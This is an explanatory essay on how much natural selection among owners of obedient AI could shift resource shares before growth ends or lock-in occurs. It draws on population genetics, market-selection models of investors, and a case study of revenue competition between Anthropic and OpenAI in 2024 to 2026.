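# How many rounds of selection fit between transformative AI and the end of growth or permanent lock-in

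## How rounds of selection are counted

Transformative AI is AI that can do most of the work people do now. One argument holds that natural selection would continue after it arrives, even if every AI system faithfully served its owner, whether a person, a company or a state. Owners would still differ in how fast their resources grow, and the faster growers would hold a rising share of the total. Whatever made them grow faster, perhaps thrift or a taste for expansion, would then have more influence on how the world runs.

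A small difference in growth rates matters only after it has compounded over many rounds of selection, and the number of rounds is limited. Growth ends when owners have used up the energy and matter within reach. Competition may end sooner through lock-in, which happens when someone entrenches a position so firmly that rivals can no longer change who holds power or which values govern its use. The growth window is the period from the automation of most work to resource exhaustion or lock-in, whichever comes first. Selection can change owners' shares if this window holds many rounds, but starting shares, head starts and luck decide most of the outcome if it holds only a few.

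In the simplest case, two owners have equally capable and obedient AI systems and differ only in how fast their resources grow. One might reinvest everything its systems produce, while the other consumes 5%.

### Doublings and replacement events

A doubling is a twofold increase in a stated resource, such as energy, machines or computing power. When owners double their resources at different rates, their shares shift gradually, and the slower owner still gets richer. A replacement event occurs when one owner loses its position to another through bankruptcy, takeover, conquest or succession.

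Growth and replacement need separate counts because a replacement can do in a day what growth does very slowly. An owner with 10% of the world's resources that absorbs a rival of equal size goes to 20%. To get there by growing 5% faster than everyone else, it would need about 23 doublings, roughly a ten-million-fold expansion of the whole economy. A takeover counts as selection if a lasting trait of the winner brought it about, because shares have then shifted towards that trait. If a storm or a lucky court ruling decided it, the shift is chance, like drift in biology. Succession is an odd case because the holdings stay in one piece while the person directing them changes, and the traits that made them grow may leave with the predecessor.

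Counting doublings instead of years also avoids confusing faster growth with more total growth. Resources limit how large the economy can get, so if AI makes it grow ten times faster, the same number of doublings happens in a tenth of the time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, discussed how to count rounds of selection in his 2007 post *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. He was answering Perry Metzger, who held that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky argued that scarcity alone creates little pressure, because evolution needs a large part of the population to die repeatedly and free up resources. He proposed treating generations as an integral over the fraction of the population that is new. In his example, if a swarm of self-replicating nanodevices ate the Earth and then stopped, less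 than one further generation might pass before the Sun died. By this measure, a growing population goes through generations even without deaths, because half of it is new after each doubling. Once growth stops, further rounds come only from replacement.

### The share formula

Let the slower owner's holdings double n times while the faster owner's double (1+d)n times. The number d is the growth gap, so d = 0.1 means 11 doublings for one owner while the other has 10. The slower owner's holdings have grown by a factor of 2^n and the faster owner's by 2^((1+d)n). Dividing one by the other, the ratio of their holdings has changed by

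2^(dn).

If the faster owner begins with a share p of the total, and everyone else grows equally at the slower rate, its share after n doublings is

p × 2^(dn) / (p × 2^(dn) + 1 − p).

An owner who starts with 10% and has a growth gap of 5% holds about 14% after 10 doublings and about 32% after 41. To reach half of everything, the owner's odds must rise ninefold, from 1 in 9 chances against to even, which requires dn of about 3.2, or some 63 doublings. Ten doublings is a thousandfold expansion, and 41 is a two-trillion-fold one, far beyond anything an economy on the Earth's surface could reach. The gaps in the table, and the other values chosen for d and for luck below, are illustrations, not estimates of how real owners differ.

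| Growth gap | Share after 10 doublings | Share after 41 doublings | Doublings needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.6% | 12.9% | 317 |
| 5% | 13.6% | 31.5% | 63 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 65.6% | 32 |
| 30% | 47.1% | 99.8% | 11 |

*An owner who starts with 10% of all resources.*

The outcome is very sensitive to d, and d may depend on how fast everyone grows. In a slow economy, an owner who spends 1% of its wealth each year while others spend nothing falls behind quickly, because it grows 4% a year while they grow 5%, a gap of about 24%. In an economy that doubles every year, the same owner grows 99% while others grow 100%, and the gap is under 1%. This kind of thrift therefore matters less during explosive growth than it does now. Spending a fixed fraction of output, as the palace-builder does, has the same effect at any growth rate.

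Shares also move at an uneven pace. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the general rule from the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average trait into two terms: the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, and the average change in the trait from parent to offspring. If offspring copy their parents exactly, the second term is zero and mean fitness rises each round by the variance in fitness divided by the mean, a result R. A. Fisher published in 1930. For owners, fitness is the factor by which holdings multiply, and its variance is greatest when fast and slow growers hold similar shares. In the worked example, the faster owner gains about 0.3 percentage points per doubling when it holds 10%, and about 0.9 points when it holds half.

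Population geneticists use the same arithmetic. In another 2007 post, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky gives the textbook approximation that a favourable mutation takes 2 ln(N)/a generations to spread through a whole population, where N is the population size and a is the mutation's advantage. A single mutant starts at odds of roughly 1 to N and has to reach N to 1, so the logarithm of the odds must rise by 2 ln(N), and each generation raises it by about a. A mutation with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, and only 875 if the population is five times larger.

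For a 1% advantage among a million individuals, the formula gives 2,763 generations. Wen-Hsiung Li's textbook *Molecular Evolution* (1997), as cited in the blog post *evolution 14 how a single mutation spreads everywhere* (2007), gives 2,900 for the same case because it counts two gene copies per individual. Similarly, an owner with a growth gap of 5% needs about 265 doublings to go from 1% of all resources to 99%.

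### Chance

Growth varies randomly, and this variation also changes owners' shares of wealth. A convenient measure is log growth, the natural logarithm of the factor by which holdings multiply. One doubling is ln 2, or about 0.69. Logs are useful here because growth compounds. For example, if an owner's wealth either doubles or falls to 40% of its previous value each round, with equal odds, it gains 20% per round on average but still shrinks in the long run, because one good round and one bad round together leave 80% of the starting amount.

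*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI lineages living alongside people, using the same principle, that natural selection favours expected log growth. In the model, an AI lineage that serves people can grow more slowly than its rivals in normal times and still outgrow them overall, because people help to restore it after a disaster. The growth gap between two owners, d, should therefore include the bad years. An owner who grows 5% faster in good times but loses nearly everything in a crash may have a negative d.

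Suppose that luck adds a random amount to the difference between two owners' log growth in each round, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s, and that luck in one round is independent of luck in the next. A round here is one doubling. The growth gap adds d ln 2 every time, so after n rounds it has contributed n × d × ln 2. Luck has contributed a spread of only s√n, since good and bad rounds partly cancel. The growth gap outweighs luck once

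n > (s / (d ln 2))².

With d = 0.05 and s = 0.2, that takes about 33 rounds. A standard deviation of 0.2 means that luck typically moves one owner about 20% ahead of or behind the other per doubling. A growth gap of 10% lowers the threshold to 8 rounds, and a gap of 1% raises it to more than 800.

Selection outweighs luck only weakly once the threshold is crossed. If luck follows a bell curve, the faster owner still has a one-in-six chance of having lost ground after 33 rounds, and about a 29% chance after 10. One standard deviation of bad luck over the 33 rounds leaves it at its starting 10%, while one standard deviation of good luck takes it to 53%.

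In the real world, persistent luck and large numbers of competitors can make selection less reliable. Luck may persist when, for example, an early contract brings the next one. A correlation of one half between neighbouring rounds triples the threshold to about 100 rounds. Among 100 owners with identical traits and the same amount of noise, the luckiest will have about three times the typical holdings after 10 doublings, while a 5% growth advantage would give an owner only 1.4 times as much as it would otherwise have. The richest owner's lead at that point would therefore mostly reflect luck, which is also a reason why selection among present-day investors is slow.

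Replacement events need different arithmetic, which the geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out for genes. In the version for organisms with one gene copy each, given in *fixation of new alleles*, the chance that a variant eventually takes over the whole population is

(1 − e^(−2Nap)) / (1 − e^(−2Na)),

where p is its starting share and N and a are again population size and advantage. Take a population of 100 and a variant that starts with 10%. With an advantage of 0.05% its chance of taking over is 10.5%, hardly more than its starting share. With 0.5% it is 15%, and with 5% it is 63%. Everything turns on the product of N and a.

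There could be very few owners. If five equal powers fought until one remained, and the formula held at such small numbers, a power with a 5% advantage would win about 24% of the time, against 20% for a power with no advantage. The comparison is loose, since states do not replace one another the way genes do, but luck does matter a great deal in a contest among a handful of large players. Chance also affects the pace of selection. Brian Charlesworth's *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation* (2020) derives approximations for the time a favourable mutation needs to take over, which varies substantially by chance even in very large populations.

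### Sorting and building

Much of the hundreds or thousands of generations that selection can take comes from starting with a single mutant. Selection among strategies already in wide use can work in far fewer rounds, which matters because the growth window is only a few dozen doublings. For example, an owner with a 10% share and a growth gap of 30% gets close to half in 10 doublings.

*Polygenic Adaptation to an Environmental Shift* models a biological case of fast sorting, in which the environment changes and a trait influenced by many genes adapts. The variants that spread were all present but rare before the change. The population reaches the new optimum long before any variant takes over completely, because selection on each one weakens as the trait nears the optimum. Similarly, the average owner could change a lot without any single owner coming to hold everything.

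Building a new complex adaptation through selection is much slower, because the parts have to spread one after another. In Yudkowsky's example, gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only in the presence of gene A. While only 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is roughly twice that, or 0.1%. So A has to spread first, over perhaps a thousand generations, then B, and then an improved A that depends on B.

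Information theory gives a rough measure of the difference. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, also from 2007, Yudkowsky measures selection in bits, where each bit eliminates half of the possibilities. If only 2 of 16 offspring survive to breed, that is 3 bits. He estimates a limit of around 1 bit per generation for mammals, though theorists dispute how far sexual reproduction raises it. Picking one strategy out of ten equally common ones takes 3.3 bits, and picking one out of a million takes 20. A few dozen weak rounds of selection therefore can't produce a design that needs hundreds of bits to specify.

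A reader of Yudkowsky's post on corporations objected that a single step of sorting can have dramatic results without any new complexity. If nanodevices carry a circuit to halt their replication and the circuit fails in one device, its descendants need no further evolution to overrun everything. The same reader cited the economist Robin Hanson's space colonisers, among whom a very rare type that burns resources to travel faster comes to dominate the frontier. Yudkowsky's conditions are for building new complexity, so they leave open how far a short growth window could change which existing owners hold the most.

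### Owners who plan and learn

Yudkowsky argued against corporate evolution on the grounds that companies copy themselves poorly. Corporations compete, sometimes die and occasionally spin off new companies, but much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who cannot be copied. If great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble their great-great-grandparents, he argued, selection accumulates over only about four generations, and the effect of anything earlier is lost. For example, if each generation retains three quarters of the selection accumulated so far, the total never exceeds four generations' worth, however many generations pass. DNA, by contrast, is copied with about one error per hundred million bases per generation.

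He granted that incompetent firms go bankrupt, and compared this to what happens with stars. We are more likely to see long-lived stars, but the next stars to form don't inherit their longevity. People deliberately design a firm's complex features, and bankruptcy adds only a few bits of information.

The part of this argument that rests on poor copying would not hold for obedient AI. An owner could run the same system, with the same instructions, in every new factory and through every change of staff. Carl Shulman described a version of this for whole-brain emulations, which are software copies of human minds. All copies of a saved emulation start with the same motives and loyalties, and the group of copies can test these exhaustively. The copies could even consent to being deleted after a limited time, before experience changes their values. Such a lasting policy can keep a growth gap constant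 over dozens of doublings, which the share formula assumes and few human firms could manage.

Accurate copying limits evolution, though, because it removes variation. Yudkowsky discussed a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to encrypt the instructions of replicating devices so that any error would scramble them and no mutant could function. A device with a lucky assembly error might still copy itself in 999.99999 seconds where the others take 1,000. After 100 doublings, that growth gap of one part in a hundred million would have changed the ratio of holdings by less than a ten-thousandth of a percent.

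Owners can also have their AI systems design better ones instead of waiting for errors, which is a more basic departure from the biological model. Harris replaces random mutation with a branching tree of programs in which each AI designs its successors, while people decide how much computing power each program's descendants get. Fitness need not rise in this model, and it can even fall steadily as a lineage designs its successors. Fitness does converge on the highest reachable level if that level is finite and every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy, which afterwards produces only copies of itself. An owner who keeps the old system running while trying out the new one does something similar. But the theorem only describes what happens as the number of generations goes to infinity. It doesn't give the number of rounds needed, which matters because a growth window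 is short.

Owners who can design don't have to build complex mechanisms as slowly as selection does. Yudkowsky observed that a programmer can devise a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argued from physics that selection can pass information from the environment into the genome only at a limited rate, and that learning and inference can exceed that limit. A new way of running an industry could therefore appear within a single doubling, but its inventor still needs many rounds to profit from it at everyone else's expense.

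One reader pointed out in the comments on the corporations post that firms copy each other's successful ideas without any reproduction taking place. Another cited Eric Beinhocker's *Origin of Wealth*, which treats the business plan as the thing that evolves. Both may be right, and the consequence for the distribution of resources is the reverse of what a biologist would expect. A business plan can spread to every owner in the world and barely change their shares of resources, whereas a gene spreads along with its carriers' descendants.

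If a growth gap starts at 5% and imitation halves it every 10 doublings, an owner who began with a 10% share would never get beyond 15 or 16%, no matter how long growth went on. A third reader objected that imitation can be slow. Few American manufacturers adopted statistical quality control between the 1930s and the mid-1980s, despite W. Edwards Deming's efforts to teach it. AI systems whose job is to watch competitors would probably be faster.

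Outside capital, by contrast, lets a good strategy expand much faster than reinvested profit would. Yudkowsky noted in *Evolutions Are Stupid* that a business earning 20% on its capital can soon attract more from investors, whereas a gene has no outside funding, like a Henry Ford who could build each new batch of cars only with the money from selling the last. But lenders and shareholders hold most of the new claims, so the resources a successful owner controls can grow far faster than its own share.

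Learning probably also changes which traits selection can act on. An owner can easily copy a rival's factory layout or trading software. To copy a rival's refusal to spend, it would have to give up whatever it wanted the resources for, and many owners will decline. Differences in skill should therefore fade as owners learn from one another, while differences in aims can last through the whole growth window. But even with a fixed 5% gap between an owner who reinvests everything and one who builds palaces, 10 doublings would raise the reinvesting owner's share only from 10% to 14%.

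## Selection among investors in financial markets

Financial markets are the best-studied case of selection by growth of wealth, but the idea began with firms. In the early 1950s, critics doubted that managers could do the calculations that profit maximisation requires. The economists Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman replied that managers didn't need to. Firms that happen to act like profit maximisers gain resources and expand, while other firms shrink unless outsiders keep funding them.

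According to Blume and Easley's *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner extended the selection argument from firms to investors in the 1960s. Cootner argued that traders who consistently forecast better than average would accumulate wealth, so their forecasts would increasingly influence prices. Blume and Easley named this claim the market selection hypothesis. Many people credit the version about investors to Friedman, which Blume and Easley say is incorrect.

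The argument has problems even for firms. Dutta and Radner showed in 1999 that firms that maximise the expected discounted sum of their dividends almost surely fail in finite time, while firms that follow some other rules have a chance of lasting forever. If new firms are varied enough, then after a long time practically all the survivors will be firms that did not maximise profits.

### Selection by betting

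In Blume and Easley's simplest example, traders bet on a random event in every period. Suppose the event is a fair coin toss. Each trader spends the same fraction of its wealth and bets the rest on heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities it believes. An accurate trader splits its bets evenly, and a mistaken one puts 60% on heads. The ratio of the mistaken trader's wealth to the accurate trader's is multiplied by 1.2 after each head and by 0.8 after each tail, so one of each multiplies it by 0.96. At that pace, the mistaken trader's share of their joint wealth falls from half to a quarter in about 54 tosses, though luck outweighs the trend for the first hundred or so.

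The price of a claim that pays out on heads is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Traders' shares of wealth change according to Bayes' rule, just as the probabilities of rival hypotheses do, so Blume and Easley describe the market as a Bayesian learner. If no trader has the right odds, the one who is closest ends up with all the wealth, and prices settle at that trader's mistaken odds.

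Blume and Easley sum up a trader's prospects in a survival index:

log β − I.

The discount factor β measures a trader's patience as the weight given to next period's consumption relative to this period's. The relative entropy I measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities, and it is zero when the beliefs are correct. Traders whose index is below the highest one vanish in the long run. The mistaken coin-bettor has an I of about 0.020. If its discount factor were 0.97 and the accurate trader's were 0.95, its greater patience would slightly more than offset its error.

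The result requires complete markets, in which traders can buy a claim on every possible event, and total resources that stay within fixed bounds. Under those conditions, attitudes to risk don't affect who survives. Total wealth in the coin example does not grow, so selection happens entirely through transfers between traders. Its speed depends on the number of bets settled, and many bets could be settled in the time the economy takes to double once.

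### Yan's survival index

In *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008), Hongjun Yan studied investors who disagree about the economy's average growth rate. Some know the true rate, while others have a wrong estimate. They trade with one another, so prices depend on everyone's beliefs. Yan gives each investor a survival index that combines the accuracy of their beliefs, their patience, and their relative risk aversion, or reluctance to risk a given fraction of their consumption. Only the investor with the lowest index survives.

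Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, analyse an economy of the same type, in which total output grows at a random rate around a fixed mean. From their equilibrium condition one can work out how the parts of the index combine. For an investor with constant relative risk aversion γ, it comes to

r + γg + b²/(2v²),

where r is the yearly rate at which the investor discounts the future, g is the economy's average log growth, b is the error in the investor's growth forecast and v is the yearly volatility of growth.

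An investor with a high r spends its wealth sooner. An investor with a forecast error makes losing bets on growth, and because b is squared, optimism and pessimism of the same size are equally harmful. Risk aversion matters because, in this model, an investor who dislikes risk also dislikes uneven consumption over time. In a growing economy, it expects to be richer later, so it spends more now.

When all investors have the same preferences, those with wrong beliefs cannot survive in the limit, but selection was "excessively slow" in Yan's calibrations. Suppose output grows 2% a year with a volatility of 3%, so the economy doubles about every 35 years. Two investors with identical preferences each start with half of total consumption, and one of them misjudges growth. The table shows how long that investor takes to fall to a quarter of total consumption if its luck is neither good nor bad.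 It uses round numbers, not Yan's calibration, to illustrate the formula and show what the speed of selection depends on.

| Error in growth forecast | Relative risk aversion of 1 | Relative risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percentage points | 494 years (14 doublings) | 1,483 years (42 doublings) |
| 0.5 percentage points | 79 years (2.2 doublings) | 237 years (6.7 doublings) |
| 1 percentage point | 20 years (0.6 doublings) | 59 years (1.7 doublings) |

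*Time for an investor with a wrong growth forecast to fall from a half to a quarter of total consumption.*

An error one fifth as large takes 25 times as long to do the same damage. Higher risk aversion also slows the process, because a cautious investor stakes less on its beliefs. The fastest cases involve heavy borrowing. With a relative risk aversion of 1, an investor who overestimates growth by half a point would eventually hold risky assets worth more than six times its own wealth, most of them bought with borrowed money. Few lenders would allow that, and an investor who holds only slightly too many shares loses ground far more slowly. With an error of half a point, luck also outweighs this trend for the first 144 years, or about four doublings.

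Selection that takes many years may still take few doublings of the economy, because today's economy takes decades to double. The investor who needs 237 years to lose half its share loses it in fewer than seven doublings. By the share formula, that corresponds to a growth gap of about 24%. At that pace, a few dozen doublings would leave the investor with almost nothing.

### Patience against accuracy

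Yan also shows that even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with wrong beliefs dominate the market. In the example above, misjudging growth by half a point adds about 1.4 percentage points a year to the index, so an investor who makes this mistake but discounts the future at 1% a year would beat accurate investors who discount it at 2.5%. An error of 0.2 points adds only 0.22 percentage points, which a relative risk aversion of 2.8 against everyone else's 3 would more than offset. The winner can stay wrong, and prices will come to reflect its error because it holds most of the wealth.

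In *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices*, Easley and Yang model two investors, one of whom is loss-averse, meaning that this investor feels losses on shares more strongly than gains. The loss-averse investor therefore invests too cautiously and, if the two are otherwise alike, ends up with a share of wealth that falls towards zero. But after 100 years, which is just under three doublings of an economy growing at 2% a year, the loss-averse investor still has, on average, more than half of their initial share. They stop affecting share prices much sooner, because they withdraw from the stock market.

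A 2% advantage in the patience parameter is enough to reverse the outcome and let the loss-averse investor dominate. A somewhat greater willingness to postpone consumption in return for interest, which raises that investor's saving rate by almost two percentage points, has the same effect. Both advantages increase saving, and a saving rate one percentage point higher can help an investor more than a good forecast.

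An investor's survival also depends on how it takes risks. Bottazzi and Dindo (2014), in *Evolution and market behavior with endogenous investment rules*, recount Blume and Easley's earlier result that when all traders save at the same fixed rate, the best rule for survival is to maximise expected log growth. The best-informed trader can then vanish if it follows another rule, so an owner who bets too timidly or too heavily can lose to a less informed rival.

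### Faster selection, or none

An investor who makes mistakes about many assets loses much faster. *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy* (Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden, 2013) calibrates a market in which an irrational investor who misjudges expected returns by 20% loses almost 95% of its consumption and wealth in about 25 years, or roughly 0.7 doublings at 2% growth. Earlier studies with a single asset found only modest losses. Relative entropy adds up over independent bets, which may explain the difference. In the coin example, a trader who misjudges ten coins at once loses ground ten times as fast as one who misjudges a single coin.

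Other changes to the model stop selection altogether. Yan assumed constant relative risk aversion, which Kogan and colleagues show is a borderline case. In one family of their examples, an investor with a wrong forecast vanishes if relative risk aversion stays constant or falls as consumption rises, but survives if risk aversion rises even slightly. The investor who is ahead becomes more cautious as it gets richer, which lets the other keep up. In one of their economies, the mistaken investor's share tends towards one half. Selection still works if investors' risk aversion has an upper limit.

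Bottazzi and Dindo drop the assumption that traders foresee future prices correctly. Their traders follow rules that respond to current and past prices, so the wealthiest traders, by influencing prices, affect how well every rule performs. Two rules may each grow faster at the prices set by the other, in which case neither can drive the other out. If each rule instead does best at the prices it sets itself, starting shares can decide the outcome, because a rule that already holds nearly all the wealth keeps its position, while the same rule starting with a small share may never grow.

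Turnover among investors can also block selection. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), new investors keep entering the market and old ones die. Prices reflect the beliefs of people who became rich by being right in the past, and investors whose beliefs are now better die before they have time to profit. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) models strategies that spread according to how well they perform. Whether the less rational type persists depends on differences in frictions and on how the types affect each other's returns.

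Learning does not by itself prevent selection. In Muraviev's (2011) *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses*, investors revise their growth estimates and compare their consumption with that of others, but only one survives in the long run.

### Owners with AI advisers

How far these results apply to owners of AI systems depends partly on how forecast errors change when growth speeds up. Suppose the economy doubles every year, but owners still misjudge yearly growth by half a percentage point and volatility stays at 3%. The share of the investor in the table with a relative risk aversion of 1 would then take 79 doublings to fall from a half to a quarter, instead of 2.2. If errors and the variance of growth both rose in proportion to growth, the figure would remain 2.2. Owners could easily make errors that large in an economy without precedent, at least at first.

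This kind of selection depends on investors disagreeing, and good advice for everyone would remove much of that disagreement. Kogan and colleagues describe two investors who don't know the growth rate and learn it from the same data by Bayes' rule. Both survive, however biased their initial estimates, because their beliefs converge quickly enough. If one of them knows the rate exactly from the start, the other does not survive. So if AI advisers were equally good, owners would differ mainly in patience and attitude to risk.

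Small, lasting differences between advisers could still matter. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) shows this for competing learning algorithms. An algorithm's regret is how far its log wealth falls short of what the best fixed strategy would have achieved in hindsight. An algorithm survives only if its regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than some constant. A "no-regret" algorithm makes few assumptions about the world, and its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Its share of wealth still shrinks to zero when it competes against a Bayesian that chooses among a finite set of models including the true one.

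But if the Bayesian's set of models doesn't include the true one, or if the Bayesian makes tiny random errors in updating, its regret grows in proportion to time and the no-regret algorithm drives it out of the market. Easley and colleagues propose hybrids that avoid most of this risk, for example by running both methods and switching when the Bayesian falls too far behind.

Selection is very slow when regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If an owner's regret exceeded a rival's by half that logarithm, its wealth relative to the rival's would fall to a tenth after 100 rounds and a hundredth after 10,000. When regret grows in proportion to time, losses are exponential, as they are for the trader with the wrong odds on a coin. Automated traders might settle thousands of bets within one doubling, so a persistent flaw could ruin an owner early in the growth window, although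 a competent adviser would probably notice the losses and stop betting.

An owner can also decline to bet. In Blume and Easley's example, a trader who divides its money in line with market prices keeps the same share of wealth whatever happens, if it spends at the same rate as everyone else. Holding a proportional slice of the whole market has this effect. Among owners who did so, only differences in spending would shift shares. Those differences could be larger than among present-day investors if some owners consumed half of their output and others almost none. But if nearly everyone reinvested nearly everything, differences in patience would have little effect on shares, since owners who reinvest 98% and 99% of their output have a growth gap of only about 1%.

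This defence works only if owners can buy a share of every asset. A private AI company may refuse to sell shares, and a state will rarely sell its territory or its armed forces. Owners who can't hold part of a rival's assets have to rely on their own, so a bad decision about where to build factories could reduce their share of wealth even if they never placed a financial bet. A few very large owners would also move prices whenever they traded, whereas Easley and colleagues assume that each investor is too small to affect prices.

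Holdings that can't be sold also limit how fast an impatient owner can decline. An investor can sell its capital and spend the proceeds, and if it is impatient enough, it soon has nothing. A state that consumed everything it produced but never sold its land or machines would keep them, though its holdings would still halve relative to its rivals' each time theirs doubled.

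## Competition among AI developers and the room left for better software

AI developers compete with products as well as with capital, and the leading model is usually overtaken within weeks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In 2026, Epoch AI measured how long each model had held the highest score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, including Claude 3 Opus, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest lead in that period was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1.

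### Turnover of models and companies

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead changed hands 17 times. Going by the scores and release dates in Epoch's table, only 10 of those changes were between companies. In the other seven, a company overtook its own earlier model. Two of the ten fell on 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored slightly higher. If Anthropic's lead of less than a day doesn't count, eight changes between companies remain.

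From February 2024 to the end of June 2026, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held the top place, OpenAI for about 80% of the time, Anthropic for about 15% and Google for about 5%. The leading model was replaced 17 times, but none of the three companies was replaced, because none lost its business to another.

Many of these changes were also tiny. GPT-5.3 Codex beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.3 points, but Epoch's confidence interval for each score is about 10 points wide. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 missed the lead by the same margin in June 2026. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change at the top, and says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

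A company can survive being overtaken if customers barely notice the difference. The economist Brad DeLong argues in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that the market is no longer winner-take-all if the top model's lead over other models really has shrunk from 26% to 6%.

### A reversal in revenue

Revenue has shifted much more than the ranking of models. Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current pace of sales extended to a full year) was $87 million in January 2024 and $1 billion that December, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024, according to Sherwood News, to over $40 billion in August 2026, according to The Business Times.

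| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue in 2024 | $1 billion (December) | $6 billion |
| Annualised revenue in summer 2026 | $65 billion | $40 billion |
| Doublings in between | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |

Anthropic's share of its combined revenue with OpenAI rose from 14% to 62%. This took fewer than three doublings of OpenAI's revenue, because Anthropic's revenue grew about 120% faster than OpenAI's. If it had grown only 5% faster, the same shift would have taken about 66 doublings.

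Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to its share prospectus (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). That is almost four doublings in a year. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue nearly tripled in a year, which is about one and a half doublings (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026).

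Axios reported in late September 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was near $70 billion, which is hard to reconcile with later figures. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $10 billion, equivalent to $40 billion a year, and that OpenAI told investors in September its annual pace was about $50 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the pace was no higher two months later, though this minor outlet is the only source for that claim.

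The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the full value of sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some such sales. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If, for illustration, those partners kept 30% of these sales, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would be about $14 billion by OpenAI's method, still ahead of OpenAI's.

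### Selection or luck

Luck of the size assumed in the earlier illustration can't explain a change this large. If luck typically moves one owner 20% ahead of another per doubling, it would produce a lead of about 40% over 2.7 doublings, but Anthropic gained almost tenfold on OpenAI. Either Anthropic had a real advantage, or luck affects young AI companies far more than the illustration assumes.

Anthropic had an advantage in software for programmers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites The Wall Street Journal, which credited Anthropic's higher sales partly to its popular coding tool. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) put Anthropic's share of business use at 32% and OpenAI's at 25%, down from half in 2023. In coding, Anthropic's share was 42%. Anthropic gained this share while rarely leading Epoch's index, so business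 customers seem to have cared more about performance on particular tasks than about a general score.

But selection requires a lasting trait, and the growth gap didn't last. Anthropic's revenue grew by more than 140% in the second quarter of 2026 and by only 47% in the third, when OpenAI's grew slightly faster. OpenAI had released new models, cut prices and put more effort into AI agents that automate work. Its president, Greg Brockman, said most of its revenue now came from business customers too.

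The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower quarter to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'. He mentions complaints about several versions of Claude Opus, concerns about Claude Fable's data retention, and OpenAI's impressive new model, GPT-6 Astra. He expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. One quarter is too short to show that the advantage has gone for good, but an advantage that depends on how people receive the latest model can't be counted on to last for dozens of doublings.

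Anthropic's revenue also depends heavily on a few customers. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, its five biggest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and two customers provided nearly a quarter in 2025. Many large clients have no long-term contract. If one leaves, Anthropic could lose several per cent of its revenue for reasons that may have nothing to do with the company's traits.

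The reversal therefore looks more like the result of a well-timed product than of selection. If rivals soon match the product, the shift counts as chance, even if building it took great skill. An ability to find such products repeatedly would be a lasting trait, but a single reversal can't show that a company has it. Anthropic also attracts attention because it grew so fast, which makes it more likely that luck contributed.

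A developer's share of revenue can also differ from its share of resources. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, when OpenAI's latest valuation was $852 billion. By November, Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its stock-market listing, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined valuation was about 53% both times, although its revenue had pulled far ahead of OpenAI's in between.

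These valuations also don't describe what the founders own. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand. Outside investors hold claims on that money, while the seven founders keep control of the company through a special class of shares. Saini and Wang note in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that Google, which competes with Anthropic, has also invested billions of dollars in it. When Anthropic wins a customer from Google, Google gets part of the gain back as a shareholder.

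### How much better software and chips could get

Revenue can't double at this pace for much longer, since another 11 doublings would take Anthropic's past the output of today's world economy. The technology has more room to improve. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) measures that room in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. If a new training method gets the same result from half the computation, effective compute doubles.

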